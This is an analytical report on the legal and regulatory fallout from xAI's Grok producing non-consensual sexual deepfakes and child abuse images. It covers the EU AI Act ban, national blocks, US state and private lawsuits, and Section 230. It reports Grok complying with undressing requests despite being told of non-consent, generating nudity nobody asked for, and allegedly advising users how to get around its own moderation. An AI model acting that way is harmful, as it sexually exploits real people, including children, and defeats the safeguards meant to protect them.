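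The AI Act's new ban forbids anyone to sell, put into service or use an AI system that makes realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's "intimate parts", or of the person in sexually explicit activities, without consent. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) quotes the requirement that consent be "freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit". The person must have agreed to the particular image, so consent to one nude deepfake does not cover another. A parallel clause bans systems that generate CSAM.

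The EU ban on nudification apps doesn't exempt general-purpose generators such as Grok. It covers systems whose purpose is to create the banned content and also those that providers put on the market without reasonable safety measures, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on 'nudification' apps* (2026). Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples of these measures. Any case against xAI would therefore depend largely on how well its filters work. The authorities would have to decide what failure rate is compatible with "reasonable" measures, and the published accounts of the ban don't give one.

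The ban may miss many of the pictures that caused the outcry. A picture of a woman in a bikini does not show her intimate parts in the ordinary sense, and it does not necessarily show sexually explicit activities. Cartoons of real people are probably not covered either, because the ban applies only to realistic images. The American Take It Down Act has much the same gap for bikini pictures. The Canadian ruling is broader in this respect, because it depends on how sensitive an image is and what harm it does, not on a list of body parts.

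Fines for breaches can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. National authorities are the main enforcers, and some are not ready. In late November, 81 members of the European Parliament complained that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework for enforcing the ban, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026). Ireland's AI Office, which many large technology companies will have to deal with, was five months old.

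Researchers found in a study for Green members of the Parliament that nine of the ten leading nudification sites were still accessible in the EU on the day the ban began. The ten sites had drawn more than 38 million visits worldwide in October, including over six million from the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). One day is too early to judge the law, but the sites' operators had known the date for months. The Commission has formally asked Apple, Google and Meta how they are preventing the spread of such tools, and xAI was not among the companies named.

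Vergnolle questions whether Europe needed another prohibition when it had not yet enforced its existing law. She has a good case where X is concerned, because the Digital Services Act plainly covers what the @Grok account posts there. But that Act can only reach AI tools built into a large platform or search engine, not separate nudification apps, as Tech Policy Press' *EU moves to regulate AI nudification but key challenges remain* explains. The same problem could arise with Standalone Grok if X persuades the Commission that the app is not part of its service, although the AI Act applies to the app either way.

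### Indonesia, Malaysia and India

The fastest sanctions came from Asia. Indonesia blocked access to Grok on 10 January, while users could still make the images in large numbers, and Malaysia followed a day later. Malaysia lifted its block on 23 January after X had introduced further safeguards. Indonesia restored access on 1 February, on condition that the company kept to the improvements it had promised in writing. SpaceX probably had these blocks in mind when it told investors in June that it had already lost access to certain markets.

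On 2 January, India's technology ministry gave X 72 hours to report what it was doing about obscene images. India did not block Grok, but the ministry threatened to remove X's legal protection from liability for users' posts. About a week later, X acknowledged shortcomings, blocked around 3,500 pieces of content and deleted more than 600 accounts.

The two blocks and the ultimatum led to quick promises and some deletions, but not to any measurement of how well the filters worked afterwards. X announced its restrictions on 14 January, within days of the blocks and two days after Ofcom opened its case, so nobody outside the companies can tell which of these actions had the most influence.

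Like X's own geoblock, a national block doesn't protect a woman in Jakarta from Grok users abroad. The blocks were useful mainly as a threat to the company's business, and only until the governments lifted them.

### Who can order, who can fine

| Authority | Fines | Power over the service | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy Commissioner of Canada | None | Can only recommend | Findings in June, commitments under review |
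| Ofcom | Up to £18 million or 10% of qualifying revenue | Can ask a court to block a site | X under investigation as of October |
| European Commission | Up to 6% of turnover | Can order interim measures | Undecided on 3 December |
| Irish Data Protection Commission | Up to 4% of turnover | Can order a company to stop processing data | Inquiry opened in February |
| National authorities under the AI Act | Up to €35 million or 7% of turnover | Can take a system off the market | Ban in force since 2 December |
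| Indonesia and Malaysia | Not used | Blocked Grok directly | Access restored by 1 February |

The Canadian commissioner has the weakest powers of the regulators in the table but has published the most detailed findings, partly because a recommendation is easier to issue than a fine. He could publish once he had reached a view, whereas Ofcom and the European Commission must each prepare a decision that may have to withstand years of litigation by one of the richest men in the world.

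Maximum fines depend heavily on how much of SpaceX's revenue a regulator counts. If the European Commission counted all of it, the maximum of 6% of annual revenue would be about $1.9 billion, based on SpaceX's second-quarter revenue. If it counted only the AI business, which includes X, the maximum would be about $600 million. Either would far exceed the €120 million fine that X is already contesting, but regulators seldom impose the maximum.

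A suspension would have a more immediate effect than a fine, and in January it would have prevented more harm. Of the authorities in the table, only Indonesia's and Malaysia's cut off access that month, and only for users in their own countries.

Victims' organisations can go to court without waiting for a regulator. Offlimits, the Dutch foundation that had run its own tests of Grok, sued the companies in Amsterdam and won an interim judgment after a hearing in March. At the time of the hearing, Ofcom was still carrying out its audit and the European Commission's case was less than two months old.

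## State enforcement and private lawsuits in the United States

Two states, the city of Baltimore and several groups of victims have sued over Grok's images. xAI has also sued a user, one of the women depicted and the state of Minnesota.

### California's order and the joint letter

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation into xAI on 14 January, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Faces California AG Probe Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026) reported. Two days later he sent the company a cease-and-desist letter, a formal demand that carries no penalty but often precedes a lawsuit. According to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* (2026), he demanded that xAI stop creating or disclosing sexually explicit deepfakes of people who had not consented, stop creating sexual images of minors, and stop helping others do either.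 Bonta gave the company five days to confirm what steps it was taking.

The part about helping others may be the most useful to California. The companies have always argued that the user makes the image, but even if a court agreed, xAI could still have broken the law by facilitating it. However, the demands about adults cover only "sexually explicit material", and many of the January pictures showed women in bikinis.

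On 23 January, a bipartisan group of 35 attorneys general, from 31 states, three territories and the District of Columbia, sent xAI a joint letter. They demanded to know how xAI would make Grok incapable of producing non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material, remove the images Grok had already produced, act against the users responsible, and let X users decide whether Grok could edit their content (Wisconsin Department of Justice, 2026).

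The attorneys general acknowledged that xAI's measures seemed to have reduced the volume of images but wanted assurances that the safeguards would last, according to the D.C. Attorney General's *Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood of Nonconsensual, Sexually Explicit Images*. They also wrote that the ability to make such images "appears to be a feature, not a bug", in a passage quoted by the Pennsylvania Attorney General.

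No image generator could meet the first demand if it is taken literally, because every filter misses something. The fourth is much easier to meet, because a switch that stops Grok from editing a user's photos doesn't need a classifier to decide whether a picture is sexual or whether the woman in it is real. It would therefore work for bikini pictures as well as nudes. It wouldn't work for photos that somebody had saved and uploaded elsewhere.

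### What Oregon and Virginia allege

Oregon and Virginia, which had both signed the joint letter, filed separate but coordinated lawsuits on 23 November. *Virginia and Oregon sue Musk's SpaceX over Grok's sexual deepfakes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that these were the first by American states over Grok's images, so California had evidently not sued by then. SpaceX had told investors in October that Virginia was considering legal action.

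The two attorneys general, Dan Rayfield of Oregon and Jay Jones of Virginia, both Democrats, relied on their states' consumer-protection laws. These laws let a state sue a business for misleading the public or treating it unfairly, without first finding each person harmed. This helps here because many of the people pictured don't know the images exist.

The states first argue that the companies misled people about safety. *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images* (Silverman, 2026) reports that Oregon cites X's "zero tolerance" policy on child sexual exploitation and xAI's rules against sexualising children, and alleges that users did not get the protection these led them to expect. OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk’s AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026) reports Virginia's allegation that X's January announcement was also misleading, because users could still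 make such images with the standalone app and website.

Virginia's allegation about the announcement is weaker than it sounds, because X had not mentioned Standalone Grok, so images made there don't show that the announcement was literally false. However, under American consumer law, courts generally consider the overall impression a statement makes, and Bloomberg's headline shows that even journalists took the announcement to cover all of Grok. The phrase "zero tolerance" is broad enough to include Standalone Grok, but a judge may consider it too vague to mislead anyone.

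The second half of the theory is that the companies released a product without the safeguards it needed. Oregon calls their practices "unconscionable" and alleges that Grok lacked adequate filters on requests and results, independent evaluations, monitoring of the tricks users were discovering, and red-teaming, in which testers try to break the safeguards before release.

Virginia quotes Grok's published system prompt, which included the instruction to "assume good intent" and stated that words such as "teenage" or "girl" did not necessarily mean someone was underage. The opposite instruction would have been safer for a system that also makes sexual images, although the wording has an innocent explanation, since people often call adult women girls. Jones alleges that the weak safeguards were deliberate, to help a lagging product catch up, and that the January paywall only made the abuse profitable.

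Both states also allege that Grok can still make non-consensual sexual images. According to The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot’s generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026), they claim that Grok "even advises users how to circumvent its own limited moderation measures". These allegations would matter more to an injunction than to penalties, because a court ordering a company to change needs to know what the product does now.

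### The states' evidence

The states rely heavily on journalists' investigations and on the Center for Countering Digital Hate's January estimate. The Center estimated that there were millions of images, and nobody has counted the people in them, but The Record reported that Jones and Rayfield said millions of people were victims. Oregon also says that nearly 30% of the sexualised images of children that the Center found were still public a week or more later. That is about 30 of the 101 such images in the Center's sample.

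Oregon also cites figures from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. Reports of suspected child exploitation from xAI and X Corp. together rose 88%, from 116,850 in December 2025 to 220,234 in January 2026. Oregon treats this as evidence of weak safeguards. The rise may reflect weak safeguards, but the reports cover everything on X as well as Grok, and better detection would also increase the number. xAI told the US Senate that by 10 January it had resubmitted improved versions of earlier reports on 28,255 users. If the January total includes those resubmissions, they could explain a good part of the rise.

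Oregon also alleges that fewer than 13,500 of more than 135,000 reports from xAI initially contained enough information for investigators to act on. The total matches xAI's own figure for 2025, so the failure rate of over 90% probably predates the company's rebuilt reporting tools.

### Penalties and SpaceX's reply

Both states want injunctions against the alleged practices, civil penalties, their legal costs and the return of illegal profits. Virginia is asking for $2,500 for each wilful violation and would prove the number of violations at trial. The total will depend mainly on how the court counts them. For example, it would be $7,500 if the court counted three misleading announcements, but $2.5 billion if it counted each of a million Virginians who had seen them.

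According to Silverman, a company spokesperson replied that the offenders had knowingly broken its terms and had been "working aggressively to circumvent our safeguards". The spokesperson added that classifiers now check every request before Grok generates an image and every resulting image afterwards.

The reply is hard to accept as a description of January, because Grok often complied even when Reuters' reporters told it the person had not consented. It may be more accurate for recent months, since Grok seems to refuse more requests now. But it doesn't answer the consumer-protection claim, because the companies could still have misled everyone else about how well the safeguards worked, even if every offender broke the terms.

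### Baltimore's earlier suit

Baltimore sued on similar grounds on 24 March, eight months before the states, under its own consumer-protection ordinance. City of Baltimore's *Complaint* (2026) seeks civil penalties, an injunction, restitution and the companies' profits from the alleged practices. It alleges that residents who use X saw illegal images in their feeds, and that any photo they posted of themselves or their children could be turned into a deepfake.

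Baltimore's best argument is that the companies broke their own rules through Grok. X told its users that it banned non-consensual sexual content. A platform can normally say that a user broke such a ban, but these images came from an account that xAI operates.

### Ashley St. Clair and the fight over Texas

St. Clair sued xAI in New York on 15 January. Bloomberg Law's *Ashley St. Clair Sues Elon Musk's xAI Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026) describes it as a harassment suit. She alleges that Grok altered real photos of her, including some from her childhood, to show her naked or in other sexual contexts. She also alleges that xAI did not take the images down after she asked it to, both publicly and privately.

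xAI sued St. Clair in Texas in return. It argues that she broke the terms of service by suing in New York, according to Law360's *X.AI Says Suit Against Mother Of Musk's Child Should Go On*. *Federal Judge Won't Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok's Sexual Images* (Mealey's, 2026) reported in July that a federal judge in New York had refused to delay the transfer of a woman's deepfake suit to Texas. Mealey's does not name the woman, but the case appears to be St. Clair's. She had asked an appeals court to intervene, and the judge thought she was unlikely to succeed. The ruling did not decide whether xAI was liable for the images.

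X's terms have directed lawsuits to northern Texas since November 2024. X is headquartered elsewhere in the state, and Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, called the choice "a form of judge shopping" in KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit*. But three judges in the California district where the class action is pending have already enforced the clause.

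### The class action

On 23 January a South Carolina woman, suing as Jane Doe, filed a proposed class action in federal court in San José. According to the *Class Action Complaint* (2026) by her lawyers at Berger Montague, she posted a fully clothed photo on 2 January and found the next day that Grok had published an altered version showing her in a revealing bikini. X at first refused to remove it, and she reported it several times a day until X took it down on the third day. By then more than 100 people had seen it. She alleges that she lost about five hours' pay and feared that her employer would think the picture was genuine.

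Her lawyers rely on several legal theories:

- product liability, on the ground that Grok's design was defective and a safer one was feasible;
- negligence towards the people whose photos Grok alters;
- public nuisance;
- use of people's likenesses to sell Grok, for which California law provides at least $750 per person;
- defamation.

Product liability probably fits the facts best. In Reuters' tests, three rival systems refused the requests that Grok often fulfilled, so a safer design existed. Doe's likeness claim is harder to prove because she must connect her picture to the sale of Grok. She alleges that the ability to make such images drives subscriptions and that the free access in early January worked like a trial period. Defamation requires a false statement of fact. Anyone who saw the @Grok account post the picture had reason to doubt that it was real, though someone who received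 a saved copy might not have.

Some of the complaint's claims are overstated. Berger Montague alleges that any one of several missing safeguards, properly used, would have prevented the deepfakes altogether. One of these is removing sexual images from the training data, but that would do little to stop a model from learning what a bikini looks like. The lawyers also write that requests did not slow down after the paywall, but the estimate they cite, 1,500 deepfakes an hour on 9 January, is high yet far below the January averages of 6,700 or more.

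The case now has four plaintiffs. One of the newer ones is a New Jersey man who posted a shirtless photo and found two altered versions the next day. Another is a woman whose father allegedly used Grok to sexualise childhood photos of her. The resulting images did not appear on X, so she might not have been covered by the original complaint, which included only people whose deepfakes Grok had both created and spread.

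xAI asked the court to pause the case during related criminal proceedings and to transfer it to Texas. It argued that the three plaintiffs who use X had clicked "Got it" on notices of new terms and kept using their accounts. Their lawyers answered that the company had produced no screenshots of the sign-up pages, and that the man had joined in 2009, when the terms did not bind users to later changes. The fourth plaintiff is not known to use X at all. An argument based on X's terms is much weaker against her, as it would be against any victim who never had an account.

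The plaintiffs have won the rulings so far. *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says* (Kim, 2026) reports that on 30 July the judge let them keep their pseudonyms because their fears of retaliation were reasonable. The court later refused to pause the case or transfer it to Texas, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. Neither ruling indicates how the judge will rule on the claims themselves.

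### The Tennessee teenagers

In March three teenagers from Tennessee sued xAI in a California federal court, alleging that Grok had turned photos of them into CSAM. Miller (2026) writes in *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits* that their case could test the limits of platform immunity.

A Wyoming plaintiff, Jane Doe 4, seems to have joined them since. According to an account quoted in Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026), she alleges that her stepfather used Grok to make more than 7,000 abusive images from one childhood photo. She also alleges that when xAI reported him in February, it sent only the original photo and then did not respond to police requests for the generated images. If true, this contradicts xAI's assurance to the Senate that every report from 2026 would contain the details investigators needed. The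 July article mentions no ruling in the case.

Another proposed class action in California alleges that xAI uses Grok's abusive images to train it, according to Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says*. The plaintiff would probably need xAI's internal records to prove this.

### Does Section 230 cover images that Grok made?

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information provided by someone else. If a user uploads a defamatory post to X, the victim can generally sue the user but not X. The protection doesn't apply to content that the service is responsible for creating or developing, even "in part". xAI's protection for Grok's pictures therefore depends on whether they come from the user, from xAI or from both.

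xAI's best argument is that the user supplies everything that makes the picture wrongful. He chooses the woman, uploads her photo and asks for her clothes to be removed, while Grok applies the same process it would use to change the colour of a wall. In a 2008 case about the housing website Roommates.com, the federal appeals court for California held that a service keeps its immunity when it provides neutral tools that people use unlawfully. xAI can add that photo filters and translation programs also produce something new, and that Congress can't have meant all of them to lose immunity.

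The victims' best argument is that Grok generated the body shown in the image, while the user supplied only a clothed photo and a few words. In the same 2008 case, the court denied Roommates.com immunity for requiring users to answer allegedly discriminatory questions, because the company had helped to create what was unlawful. Baltimore alleges that "Grok itself functions as the creator of these images". Doe's lawyers add that Spicy mode often produced nudity that the user had not requested.

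The victims have the stronger case, at least for the picture itself. They are suing over the undressed body, which Grok had to invent, whereas a wall filter doesn't have to invent anything about a person. Which side has the stronger case may still change from one step to the next.

| What the victim sues over | Where the content came from | Likely protection |
|---|---|---|
| Grok makes the picture | User's photo and request, Grok's image | Weak |
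| The @Grok account posts it | The same, through an account that xAI runs | Weak |
| A user saves the picture and posts it on X | The user, from X's point of view | Stronger |
| The company misdescribes its safeguards | The company | Little or none |

The last row helps explain why the states and Baltimore chose consumer-protection law. In a 2024 case about the messaging app YOLO, the same appeals court let users sue over the company's broken promise to unmask bullies, but held that Section 230 barred their defective-design claims. A state that sues over what X and xAI said about Grok may therefore not need to establish who created the images, a question that matters much more to Doe's product-liability claims.

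The rulings in St. Clair's case and the class action have not settled the question of immunity, because they concerned the choice of court, delay and pseudonyms. Even if xAI lost immunity, the plaintiffs would still have to prove their claims.

### xAI's suit against a user

xAI's July lawsuit against the South Carolina man concerns sexualised images of adults as well as children, according to Moon (2026), in *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes*. The company relies on an indemnity clause in its terms, under which a user must cover losses that xAI suffers because of his misuse. It wants him to pay what his alleged victims' lawsuits cost it, Techdirt reported.

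This extends the companies' claim that users bear "primary responsibility", because the user would have to cover the bill if a victim sued xAI. Even if a court rejected xAI's Section 230 defence, the user would still owe it money under the contract, regardless of who had legally created the picture. One man facing criminal charges is unlikely to be able to pay for several large lawsuits, so the suit is probably more valuable to xAI as a warning and as a public statement of its position.

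The company quotes its ban on "undressing or nudifying real persons" against him. That wording probably dates from about May 2026, so it may not have been in force when he made the images, but the rules at the time already prohibited sexualising children.

xAI also used the complaint to defend its record. It wrote that in 2026 it had suspended 52,222 accounts and made 73,604 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, leading to at least 244 arrests. The arrests are good evidence that some of the reports work. But in April the company had told the Senate that it had already made over 127,000 reports in 2026, and the total can't have fallen by July. The April figure may include resubmitted reports, or the two documents may count different things.

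### xAI against Minnesota

On 1 August Minnesota banned apps and websites that let users generate non-consensual sexualised images, and companies that break the law risk fines of $500,000, according to TechSpot's *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps*. The law applies to the companies behind the tools, so it conflicts with xAI's view that the user is responsible.

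xAI sued to block it in late July. Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026) reported that a judge asked why the company had waited three months if the matter was so urgent. Techdirt has little sympathy for Musk or for nudification apps, but considers the law too broadly drafted. On 4 September the federal judge Donovan Frank refused to block it, although the US Justice Department had supported Musk's company, according to Raw Story's *Elon Musk suffers setback in crusade to take on law* (2026). Such a refusal leaves the law in force but doesn't normally settle whether it is constitutional.

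### The DEFIANCE Act

The Take It Down Act gives victims a way to have images removed, but not a right to sue for damages. The DEFIANCE Act would add that right. Victims could sue anyone who knowingly made a sexual deepfake of them in order to share it, or who shared or solicited one. They could claim $150,000 without proving a financial loss, or $250,000 if the deepfake was connected with sexual assault, stalking or harassment.

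The Senate passed the bill without objection on 13 January 2026, during the Grok scandal, and sent it to the House of Representatives. The bill will lapse unless the House passes it before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

For someone like Doe, $150,000 would be 200 times the minimum she can claim under California's likeness law. However, the bill covers realistic intimate images, so her bikini picture might not qualify. It would also be easier to use against users than against xAI, which could argue that nobody at the company knew about the picture. To sue the user, a victim will often need X or xAI to identify him.
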